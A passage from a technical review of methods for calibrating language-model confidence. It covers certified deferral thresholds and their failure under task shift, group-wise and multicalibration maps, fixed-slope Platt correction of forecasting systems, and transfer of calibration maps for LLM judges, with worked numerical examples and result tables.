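and reaching this minimum requires every deferred answer to be wrong. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, the minimum is 68%. With an AUROC near 0.5, deferral removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so the risk stays the same however much the system defers. No number of labels can produce a valid threshold for such a model.

Gemma3-12B failed on ARC for a different reason: it may have made unusually many errors on the calibration questions. Only 10.8% of its test answers were wrong, but all three maps left an ECE of about 0.05, as they would if the model had been right on only 84% of the calibration questions. That would be about 32 errors, well over the limit of 24. The certificate protects against accepting a bad threshold, but it often rejects a good one. A model that is wrong on 12% of questions has only about an even chance of passing with all 200 answers.

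No case passed at a 10% error budget. Even the most accurate, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, was wrong on 8.2% of the test questions, or about 16 in 200, which is twice the number allowed for certification. Certifying its full set of answers would take roughly 2,200 labels because 8.2% is so close to 10%.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with Qwen3 models that choose from a list of options. With 60 to 350 answers above a threshold, certifying a 5% error budget required an observed error rate below 2% or 3%. In five of six runs, the full system deferred every question of the kind it had been calibrated on. It stayed within the budget on new kinds of question only because it answered almost none of them.

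### Can an isotonic map have a certificate?

Shen uses one calibration set both to fit the Platt curve and to choose the threshold. This is safe because the raw confidences determine which groups of answers a threshold can keep, and the curve doesn't change those groups. Shen argues that the certificate doesn't extend to isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which levels to merge.

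The objection is too strong. An isotonic map never reverses the order of two answers, so any threshold on its output keeps exactly the answers above some threshold on the raw confidence. Merging removes some of the 20 possible groups and creates no new ones. If the bounds hold for all 20 groups, they hold for the five or so that remain, however the labels selected them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives the proof for a fixed list of thresholds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) explains more generally that a developer may use the same data to choose among thresholds that have all passed.

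Dividing δ by five, the number of isotonic levels, would be wrong because those levels depend on the labels. This would allow 26 errors in 200 instead of 24. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode omits the division altogether, which would allow 30, so a developer should follow their theorem instead. The theorem also requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas Shen takes the list from the confidences in the calibration set. Using the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100 would meet that requirement and still allow 24 errors.

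A separate labelled split would remove the objection. Kotte proves that any map learned on other data keeps the guarantee, because the map is then a fixed way of computing a score. Saeed and colleagues fit their score on half of the labels and certify thresholds on the other half. With a separate split, dividing δ by five would be legitimate. But splitting 200 labels leaves 100 for the certificate, which then allows 10 errors (10%), compared with 12% when all 200 serve both purposes. For a single stated confidence, the loss from splitting outweighs the gain. A split is necessary when a map combines several signals, because such a map can reorder the answers.

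Another way to save labels is to test thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ of 0.05, which allows 30 errors in 200. But testing may stop too early, because the strictest threshold may keep fewer than 14 answers, too few to pass at a 20% error budget even if all are correct. In one of Saeed and colleagues' runs, the first threshold failed although later ones would have passed.

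All these certificates concern the error rate above a threshold, not the accuracy of the probabilities. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression's true ECE approaches zero as labels accumulate, whatever the relation between score and accuracy. Platt scaling can have no such guarantee, because the true relation may not be a sigmoid. The guarantee for isotonic regression is of no practical use here, because the bound is close to 1 at 200 labels.

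### Moving a threshold from ARC to TruthfulQA

The certificate assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. To test what happens when they don't, Shen set thresholds for a 20% risk on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA. Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B had no certified threshold on ARC, so the thresholds used for them must have been uncertified.

| Model | Wrong on ARC | Wrong on TruthfulQA | Coverage on TruthfulQA | Risk on TruthfulQA |
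|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.2% | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 27.4% | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 10.8% | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% |

All five exceeded the budget. On ARC, three of the models were within it without deferring anything, so their thresholds needed to exclude little. On TruthfulQA, the models made many more mistakes but stated nearly the same confidence, so they deferred almost nothing under the ARC thresholds.

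Shen then fitted a separate temperature for each task, which already requires labels from TruthfulQA, and applied the ARC threshold to TruthfulQA on the corrected scale. Gemma3-12B came close to the budget, with a risk of 20.9% at 34.8% coverage. Llama3.1-8B's risk stayed at 49.9% because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-4B answered no questions because its temperature of 57.8 on TruthfulQA turned even a stated confidence of 99% into 0.52, below the ARC threshold.

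Kotte found similar results with six models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. In 14 of 16 transfers between data sets, the risk exceeded a 10% budget. The error rate on the new data was at least 40% in every case, so by Kotte's formula any valid rule would have had to defer at least a third of the questions.

Smaller changes do less damage. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between LongFact and FactScore, two tests of factual long-form writing, and the risk stayed broadly in line with the target. The choice of score also matters. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for a 10% budget and tested them on nine changed sets of questions, with three training runs each. For Qwen3-0.6B, a threshold on the highest option probability exceeded the budget in 15 of the 27 tests. A threshold on a logistic regression that also used the number of options and the gap between the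 top two options exceeded the budget in five.

Kotte also tried a monitor that keeps checking new labels and lets the system answer alone only while it can certify the risk. It stayed within the budget in all 16 transfers, but it needs a label for every question, including those the system answers alone. In a deferral system, people label only the questions they receive, so a company would have to pay for extra checks on the answers it meant to automate.

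## Question answering by topic: a separate histogram for each group

A threshold set on ARC failed on TruthfulQA because the same stated confidence corresponded to different accuracies on the two tasks. The same mismatch can occur within a single calibration set, as with the earlier history and chemistry questions. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four questions.

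| Question | Group | Stated confidence | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the four questions are equally common, the score is perfectly calibrated, because the average probability is 0.8. But someone who asks only group A questions gets correct answers 65% of the time, and someone who asks only group B questions gets them 95% of the time. A calibration map that uses only the score cannot fix this, because it gives all four answers the same output.

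Calibration within groups requires that, for every score p and every group s,

P(correct | score = p, group = s) = p.

The group error, as I will call it, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all combinations of group and score. It is 0.15 in the example, although the ordinary ECE is zero.

A separate map for each group would change a confidence of 0.8 to 0.65 in group A and to 0.95 in group B. The expected Brier score would fall from 0.160 to 0.1375, a skill of 0.14, because the maps separate answers that had the same score.

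### Building the groups and their histograms

Real questions don't come with group labels, so Manggala and colleagues construct the groups from the text:

1. DistilBERT, a small language model, turns each question and its answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, like the one used earlier to cluster code revisions.
2. A kd-tree divides the embeddings into cells. It splits them at the median of the first number, then splits each half at its own median of the second number, and so on. Three levels of splits make eight cells.
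3. Each cell gets its own histogram, with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. A cell with n labelled answers gets n/b bins, rounded down, so that every bin has at least b answers.
4. For a new answer, the program finds the cell, then the bin, and returns the accuracy of that bin. A few answers lie outside the range of the embeddings used to build the tree, and these get the output of one histogram fitted on all the data.

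Building the tree requires questions and answers but no correctness labels. The cells do not always match topics, since a tree with seven levels uses only seven of the 768 numbers. Manggala and colleagues show three random cells from such a tree. One is mostly about water and one about animals, but the third seems to group questions by their form.

### A shared curve for cells with few labels

In a cell with few answers, the histogram fits noise. The second version of the method therefore starts with a logistic curve that has a common part and a part for each cell:

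ln(p / (1 − p)) = (B₀ + Uₛ) + (B₁ + Vₛ)h,

where h is the stated confidence as a proportion. B₀ and B₁ are the same for all cells, while Uₛ and Vₛ adjust the intercept and slope for cell s. The fit pulls these adjustments towards zero, and the pull is stronger in cells with fewer labels. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

As an example with plain accuracies, suppose the overall accuracy is 0.70, the true accuracies of the cells vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of the n labelled answers in one cell are right. The weight on the cell's own accuracy is about 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.21/n). With 10 labels, the weight is 0.32 and the estimate is 0.64, while 100 labels raise the weight to 0.83 and bring the estimate down to 0.53.

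Manggala and colleagues fit the curve on half of the calibration set and build the histograms on the other half. In each bin, they average the curve's outputs instead of the labels, as in the hybrid of Kumar and colleagues. The second half therefore needs no correctness labels, which could save a developer a lot of work.

### The guarantee with 50 labels per bin

For the version that uses only labels, Manggala and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every output in every cell is within ε of the true accuracy, where

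ε = √( ln(2N / (bα)) / (2(b − 1)) )

and N is the total number of labels. N/b is roughly the total number of bins, so this is nearly the same bound as for a single histogram with that many bins.

Eight groups with five bins each and b = 50 labels per bin require 8 × 5 × 50 = 2,000 labels. In practice, this takes about 2,400, because the labels don't divide evenly among the groups and a group with 249 would get only four bins. With 2,000 labels and α = 0.1, the bound ε is 0.26, which is too loose to be very useful. The typical error is much smaller, about 6.5 percentage points when accuracy is 0.7. Reducing ε to 0.1 with the same 40 bins requires b = 336, or about 13,400 labels.

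Splitting the labels by group increases sampling error, so it helps only if the groups differ enough. With an accuracy of 0.7 and 2,000 labels in total, the mean squared sampling error is about 0.0005 for a single histogram with five bins and 0.0042 for eight such histograms. The split therefore improves the Brier score only if the standard deviation of accuracy between groups, at the same stated confidence, is more than about six percentage points.

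When the histograms average a curve's outputs instead of labels, ε grows by ν, the largest gap between the average output and the true accuracy at any score. Manggala and colleagues define ν over all the cells together, but the guarantee holds only if the gap is bounded within each cell. In the four-question example, a shared curve that returns 0.8 has ν = 0 but is wrong by 0.15 in both groups, however large b is.

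### Two answers at 95% with different probabilities

Like the bound of Gupta and Ramdas, the theorem assumes distinct scores, so the code adds random noise of about one part in ten billion to break ties between stated percentages. The noise doesn't noticeably change the score, but it can determine which bin an answer falls into.

Suppose the 200 invented answers from earlier form a single cell. With four bins of 50, the 80 answers at 95% are again split across three bins. The table shows the average outputs over many random orders.

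| Bin | Contents | Output | Share of 95% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 at 80%, 30 at 90% | 0.610 | 0 |
| Second | 30 at 90%, 20 at 95% | 0.640 | 1/4 |
| Third | 50 at 95% | 0.625 | 5/8 |
| Fourth | 10 at 95%, 40 at 100% | 0.765 | 1/8 |

If a company skips review for answers with a probability of at least 0.75, one in eight of the answers with 95% stated confidence goes unreviewed by chance. The calibration guarantee still holds, because 76.5% of the answers in the fourth bin are right, but it doesn't ensure that two answers with the same stated confidence are treated alike.

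Two bins can have different outputs even if every answer in both has the same stated confidence. GPT-5.2 stated 95% for 42% of its answers, so a cell with 250 answers would have about 105 at that value, enough to fill two bins. Any difference between the outputs of those two bins would be noise, with a standard error of seven points at an accuracy of 85%.

This matters when a person acts on individual answers, when a threshold is applied to them, or when someone has to reproduce an earlier decision. It matters little for averages over many answers, and not at all for token probabilities that are all different. When the model states its confidence as a percentage, a developer can avoid the problem by keeping all answers with the same percentage in the same bin.

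### Results on five question sets

Manggala and colleagues tested Mistral and Gemma models on MMLU, TriviaQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science), SciQ (science exam questions) and BigBench (a wide mix of tasks). Each set has between 4,835 and 20,320 questions. They used Llama 3.1 to check whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. They used 20% of each set to build the tree, 60% for calibration, 10% to choose settings such as the tree's depth, and 10% for testing.

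The table shows the group error for Mistral's stated probabilities on four of the sets. "Shared curve" is the version without adjustments for individual cells.

| Question set | Uncorrected | Platt | One histogram | Histogram per cell | With partial pooling | With shared curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.639 | 0.258 | 0.352 | 0.197 | 0.149 | 0.160 |
| SciQ | 0.451 | 0.228 | 0.458 | 0.262 | 0.203 | 0.182 |
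| TriviaQA | 0.380 | 0.270 | 0.409 | 0.242 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.561 | 0.282 | 0.447 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.225 |

The versions with a curve have the lowest errors throughout. The plain histogram per cell does worse than ordinary Platt scaling on SciQ and OpenBookQA, probably because each bin has too few labels. Results on OpenBookQA were similar with a different embedding model and with k-means clustering in place of the tree.

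Two results in the table suggest that the group methods' advantage is overstated. First, the shared curve never uses a cell's own labels, so it should return nearly the same output for a given score in every cell, as Platt scaling does, yet its group error is much lower than Platt scaling's. Second, the single histogram has a higher error than the uncorrected scores on two of the sets.

The small test sets may explain both. If only one test answer has a given combination of cell and output, the accuracy there is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated output of 0.6 is off by 0.48 on average. The single histogram could have about as many bins as all the cells' histograms together, and the group error divides each of those bins again by cell. With b = 50 and eight cells, each bin in the per-cell method gets about eight test answers, while each combination of cell and output for the single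 histogram gets about one. Chance alone would then produce an error of about 0.14 for the per-cell method and more than 0.3 for the single histogram.

Selective answering uses a confidence threshold, like the deferral rule in the previous section. To evaluate it, Manggala and colleagues computed the accuracy of the answers with confidence above each threshold from 0 to 1, then took the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area is better.

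| Question set | Uncorrected | Platt | Histogram per cell | With partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.255 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.306 |
| SciQ | 0.451 | 0.270 | 0.428 | 0.474 |
| TriviaQA | 0.582 | 0.352 | 0.618 | 0.573 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.311 | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.344 |

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so it should not hurt selective answering. The area still falls because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is right 26% of the time. Its area is 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.23. If a map corrects every score to 0.26, no answer passes a threshold above 0.26, and the area drops to 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.07, although the ranking is the same.

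The measure therefore disadvantages any map that lowers confidence. Partial pooling still beats the uncorrected scores on three of the four sets, which suggests that it found cells where the model was unusually accurate. A plot of accuracy against the share of questions answered would be a fairer test.

### Groups that overlap

A kd-tree puts each question in exactly one cell, even when the question covers two topics, as one about drug doses covers both medicine and mathematics. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) use multicalibration, which means calibrating the scores within every group on a list, even when groups overlap. They form the groups by clustering embeddings or by having a language model sort each question into categories.

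Separate histograms no longer work, because an answer in two groups would get two outputs. The basic algorithm instead corrects one group at a time:

1. Round all the scores to a grid.
2. For each combination of group and score, multiply its share of the answers by the squared gap between accuracy and score.
3. Take the combination with the largest product and shift its scores by the gap.
4. Repeat until no group has a large error.

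Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.8. Forty are only about medicine and 90% right, forty are only about mathematics and 50% right, and twenty are about both and 60% right. Of the 60 answers about medicine, 48 are right, which matches the score of 0.8. Only 32 of the 60 about mathematics are right, so the algorithm lowers those 60 scores to 0.533. Only the purely medical answers still have a score of 0.8, which is too low for them, so the next step raises it to 0.9. Ignoring rounding, two more corrections bring the shared answers to 0.6 and the purely mathematical ones to 0.5.

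Every correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration set, but the later ones are often based on very few answers and can overfit. To limit this, Detommaso and colleagues correct all scores above or below a value instead of only those equal to it, so each step uses more answers. They also fit a logistic curve to those answers instead of shifting their scores by a constant. They stop when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next correction would affect too few answers. Manggala and colleagues instead set a minimum number of answers per bin in advance and use partial pooling.

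The table shows Brier scores averaged over four open models, with the true-or-false self-check as the raw score and clusters as the groups.

| Question set | Uncorrected | One logistic curve | One histogram | Basic algorithm | With the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
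| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The basic algorithm did worse than a single histogram on all six sets. The three changes reversed this on most of them, and correcting larger sets of answers helped the most. Fitting curves without correcting larger sets made the Brier score worse on five of the six sets. But even the full method improved on a single logistic curve by at most 0.004, so most of the benefit came from calibrating at all. A logistic regression with the score and group memberships as inputs did about as well as the full method and is much simpler to fit.

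The topic results are similar. When questions were grouped by a model's own category labels, the full method had the lowest calibration error on 10 of 16 MMLU topics. In law, the full method reduced the mean squared gap from 0.126 to 0.0085, but the single logistic curve reduced it nearly as much, to 0.0096.

### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Topics may not be the best groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for regions of over- and underconfidence without choosing groups in advance. They train a new embedding that places answers with similar errors close together, then average the difference between outcome and confidence over each answer's neighbours. A penalty on small neighbourhoods keeps the method from fitting single answers. Across twelve models and four question sets, some combinations of model and question set were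 clearly overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. Other combinations had much the same bias everywhere, so a single map is enough for them.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) extends the work of Detommaso and colleagues with groups based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A language model labels the reasoning by, for example, whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

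Correcting confidence by topic alone can fall short, as it did for Qwen3-8B's answers about computer security. Among answers with a topic-corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages imply groups of 34 and 53 answers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though this is a selected example.

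The table gives Brier scores on new questions. The first column is the score for always predicting the model's accuracy.

| Question set | Constant | One histogram | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

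The single histogram has almost no skill on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Topic groups raise the skill to 0.09 and 0.12, and combining them with reasoning groups raises it to 0.20 and 0.25. Adding topics to the reasoning groups helps little except on PopQA, where the model is right only 21% of the time and the topic probably indicates which questions it answers correctly.

According to both multicalibration papers, the calibration questions must resemble the ones users will ask. Fedorova and colleagues expect signs of doubt in the reasoning to carry over to new domains better than topics do. When they tested the maps on other question sets, each map did best on the set it was fitted on, but the maps that used reasoning groups transferred well.

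## Forecasting future events: stated probabilities that are too cautious

Most of the maps so far had to lower a model's confidence, but forecasts of future events sometimes need the opposite correction. The model states the probability that an event will happen, and the outcome is 1 if it does. A forecast of 10% is therefore as confident as one of 90%. Forecasts are overconfident if they lie too close to 0% or 100%, and too cautious, or hedged, if they lie too close to 50%.

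*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. A language model, usually OpenAI's o3, searches the news in ten separate runs and states a probability in each. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the runs and searches again. If it is highly confident in its own figure, that figure replaces the average of the ten. The last step is Platt scaling on the log-odds with no intercept and a fixed slope of √3, about 1.73.

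Alur and colleagues added this step because they found that language models give overly cautious probabilities, such as 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85. The two samples of o3's reasoning they print are weak evidence of this. In one, o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming record would stand for the next month, after calculating a better than 99% chance for any single week, but that month included the Olympic Games, which could justify the lower figure. In the other, o3 gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising within a month, close to the 61% of past months in which it rose.

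They suggest that the hedging probably comes from RLHF, but they did not test this. Preference tuning usually makes stated confidence too high. Averaging forecasts is another possible cause. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that alone justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces are independent, someone who saw both would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

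The results for people fit this second explanation. Alur and colleagues also corrected the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and found a best slope of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for AIA Forecaster. Averaging may therefore explain much of the caution, but not necessarily all of it.

### What a slope above 1 does

Without an intercept, the Platt curve turns a forecast p into 1 / (1 + exp(−a ln(p / (1 − p)))). The exponential equals ((1 − p) / p)ᵃ, and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by pᵃ gives

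pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

The curve raises the forecast's odds, p / (1 − p), to the power a. A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, so it does not change. If a is above 1, odds greater than 1 grow and odds less than 1 shrink, so every other forecast moves away from 50%. For the two forecasters with independent evidence, a slope of 2 would turn 80% into the correct 94%. If both had read the same article, the correct slope would be 1.

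The table shows the effect of a slope of √3.

| Forecast | Corrected | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.669 | 0.160 → 0.110 | 0.360 → 0.447 | 0.634 |
| 0.70 | 0.813 | 0.090 → 0.035 | 0.490 → 0.660 | 0.756 |
| 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.040 → 0.007 | 0.640 → 0.841 | 0.858 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.010 → 0.000 | 0.810 → 0.957 | 0.939 |

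When an event forecast at 80% does not happen, the correction increases the squared error by 0.20. When the event happens, the correction reduces it by only 0.033, so one event that does not happen cancels the gain from six that do.

The last column shows how often the events must happen for the correction to break even. If events with a given forecast happen with frequency π, the expected squared error of a forecast f is (f − π)² + π(1 − π). The forecast closer to π therefore has the lower expected error, and the break-even point is halfway between the original and corrected forecasts. Alur and colleagues write that the correction helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%, but meeting that condition does not guarantee an improvement on average. If events forecast at 80% happen 83% of the time, the forecasts are slightly too cautious, but the correction overshoots and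 makes the Brier score worse.

### The gain on 498 questions

Alur and colleagues compared the system with and without the correction on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test whose yes-or-no questions come from prediction markets and data series such as share prices. The Brier score was 0.1140 without a correction, and the table gives the score with each correction map. The third column is cross-fitted, meaning that the map applied to each question was fitted on all the other questions.

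| Map | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain of 0.0064, or about 6%. The gain totals 3.2 over the 498 questions and would disappear if 14 events forecast at 80% had not happened. Part of it may come from the supervisor, because 0.1140 is also the score of a plain average of ten runs, while 0.1076 is the score of the full system, including the supervisor. In a separate comparison, the supervisor without the correction scored 0.1125, which would leave a gain of 0.0049 for the correction.

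Alur and colleagues report only the final scores for the other question sets, so the effect of the correction on those sets is unknown. The full system scored 0.0753 on the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, 0.1099 on a later ForecastBench release with 602 questions, and 0.1258 on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market. The market price scored 0.1106 on the last set.

All these events had already happened when the system made its forecasts. Alur and colleagues set the search tools to return only older pages, but estimate that 1.65% of the results still contained later information. Such leaks put forecasts on the right side of 50% more often, which makes a steep slope look better than it would be on open questions. They found that leaks hardly changed the Brier score, but they tested this without the correction. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of studies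 by the forecasting platform Metaculus, is skeptical of claims based on past events for this reason, though it rates Alur and colleagues' report as the best of those making such claims.

### Why the slope is fixed

Forecasting systems have few labelled examples because a fair test needs events from after the model's training cutoff, and the developer has to wait for the outcomes. By the time enough questions have resolved, a newer model may have replaced the old one.

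A fitted slope is very uncertain in such small samples. Its standard error is about 1 / √(Σ x²q(1 − q)), where x is the log-odds of a forecast and q is the corrected probability. Suppose the true slope is 1.73, half of the forecasts are at 60% or 40%, and the rest are at 80% or 20%. With 50 resolved questions, the standard error is 0.47, which is too large to rule out a slope of 1. With 500 questions, it is 0.15.

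The results in the table support the fixed value. Compared with the fixed slope, fitting the slope on the same question set improved the Brier score by only 0.0005, while fitting it on a different set worsened the score by 0.0028. Alur and colleagues kept √3 to avoid overfitting to one benchmark, although 2.27 would have scored slightly better.

The number √3 comes from a theorem about a different problem. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) study how to combine estimates from experts who each know part of the relevant information. They prove a better worst-case guarantee for a rule that averages the estimates and then moves the average away from the prior, the estimate someone would make without any expert's information. The rule multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a factor that approaches √3 as the number of experts grows.

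Their rule moves forecasts away from the prior, while the Platt curve moves them away from 50%, so the two can move a forecast in opposite directions. If the prior is 10% and the experts' average is 30%, the rule raises the forecast to 10% + 1.73 × 20% = 45%, while the Platt curve lowers it to 19%. The right factor also depends on how much the experts' information overlaps, and ten runs of one model with the same search tool probably share much of their information. The support for √3 in AIA Forecaster therefore comes from the test on 498 questions rather than from the theorem.

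### Why there is no intercept

A 30% chance of rain is the same forecast as a 70% chance of no rain, and a correction should keep the two consistent. If the first has log-odds x, the second has −x. Platt scaling with slope a and intercept b changes these to ax + b and −ax + b, and the two corrected probabilities add up to 1 only if b is zero. A map from a model's confidence in an answer to the probability that the answer is right has no such symmetry, and it often needs an intercept to correct overconfidence.

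An intercept would also pick up the way people worded the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) lists how often the answer was yes for different kinds of ForecastBench question. It was almost never yes for questions about new vaccines, and yes 99% of the time for questions about whether a swimming record would stand. An intercept fitted on one mix of questions could be badly wrong for another. But a slope alone cannot correct a model that generally gives yes too high a probability.

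The symmetry holds only for two outcomes. If three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, a slope of √3 turns these into 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to 77%, so the developer has to rescale them.

### Newer models and other set-ups

A year after AIA Forecaster, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, the correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made forecasts for related questions less consistent. When probabilities should have added up to 1, the errors in their sums were 28% larger.

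GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3, but its forecasts also came from single runs instead of an average of ten, and its prompt included a warning that the scoring penalised overconfidence. If averaging causes much of the caution, single runs should need less correction. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the increase of 0.0025.

Murphy fitted both a slope and an intercept to forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain, even though the test favoured the correction by letting the fit include forecasts of the same question for other dates. Forecasts from Kimi K2.5 improved slightly. Murphy also reports overconfidence on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, where a slope above 1 would make the forecasts worse.

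The clearest case for a slope below 1 comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), which tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The models saw only each question and its rules, with no news. The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.5, grouped by forecast probability.

| Average forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Forecast after a slope of √3 |
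|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 19% | 1% |
| 25% | 42 | 33% | 13% |
| 75% | 24 | 54% | 87% |
| 85% | 16 | 69% | 96% |
| 95% | 20 | 70% | 99% |

Across all ten groups, the best slope without an intercept is about 0.5. A slope of √3 would raise Claude's Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.241 from always predicting the 40% base rate.

Nel reports much worse calibration for GPT-5.2, but that may be due to a misunderstanding. The model probably stated its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of yes, since only one of its 300 numbers was below 50%, while its accuracy of 65% shows that it must often have answered no. If the model answers no with 90% confidence, the forecast should be 10%, but a program that reads the number as a 90% chance of yes would raise it to 98% when correcting for caution.

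AIA Forecaster also did worse without news. On 64 questions that were still open when it made its forecasts, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The right slope therefore depends on the search tools, the prompt and the number of runs as well as on the model, and a developer who changes any of these has to check the slope again.

Training on the task can remove the need for a correction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt curves with a slope and an intercept to seven models' stated probabilities about scientific results. This lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without such training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three trained on the task. For models as well calibrated as those three, a fixed slope of √3 would probably make the stated probabilities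 too extreme.

Some developers limit extreme forecasts instead. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a Metaculus survey in which 38% of the prize-winning bots capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum, and the winners that did so tended to score higher. Developers can also apply a cap after correcting forecasts with a slope above 1. With a maximum of 95%, the correction still raises 80% to 92%, but 90% becomes 95% instead of 98%.

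## Language models as judges: moving a map across eight tasks

Moving a correction to a new task has already gone wrong with the maps for GSM8K and GSMHard, the thresholds set on ARC, and two of the ticket data sets that Khan and Misri held out. Each of those tests covered only a few task changes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) moved maps between every ordered pair of eight tasks, with language models as judges. A judge is a model that grades another model's answers, which costs far less than having people grade them.

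Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer written by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, then stated a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the candidate was. The eight tasks, with 40 questions each, were GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA, HumanEval, BoolQ and StrategyQA (both yes-or-no questions), SQuAD (questions about short passages) and SAMSum (dialogues to summarise).

Testing eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on 56 ordered pairs of tasks gives 448 transfers. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the test of the first eight judges on answers from a small Llama model adds 448, for a total of 1,176.

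Each transferred map was fitted on 24 questions from its source task. When that task was the target, the same 24 questions were the test set, and the other 16 supplied labels for maps fitted on the target itself. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which a map gives a worse Brier score on the target's test questions than the judge's uncorrected scores do. The table shows the results for the first eight judges.

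| Map | Labels for fitting | Brier score | Change | Harm rate | Change, Llama answers | Harm rate, Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | | | | |
| Temperature | 24, source | 0.267 | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Platt | 24, source | 0.362 | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Beta | 24, source | 0.368 | −0.046 | 0.34 | −0.051 | 0.25 |
| Isotonic | 24, source | 0.336 | −0.078 | 0.33 | −0.113 | 0.22 |
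| Temperature, pooled | 168, seven other tasks | 0.251 | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
| Platt, reweighted | 24, source | 0.362 | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.067 | 0.23 |
| Platt, new base rate | 24, source | 0.437 | +0.023 | 0.49 | +0.043 | 0.59 |
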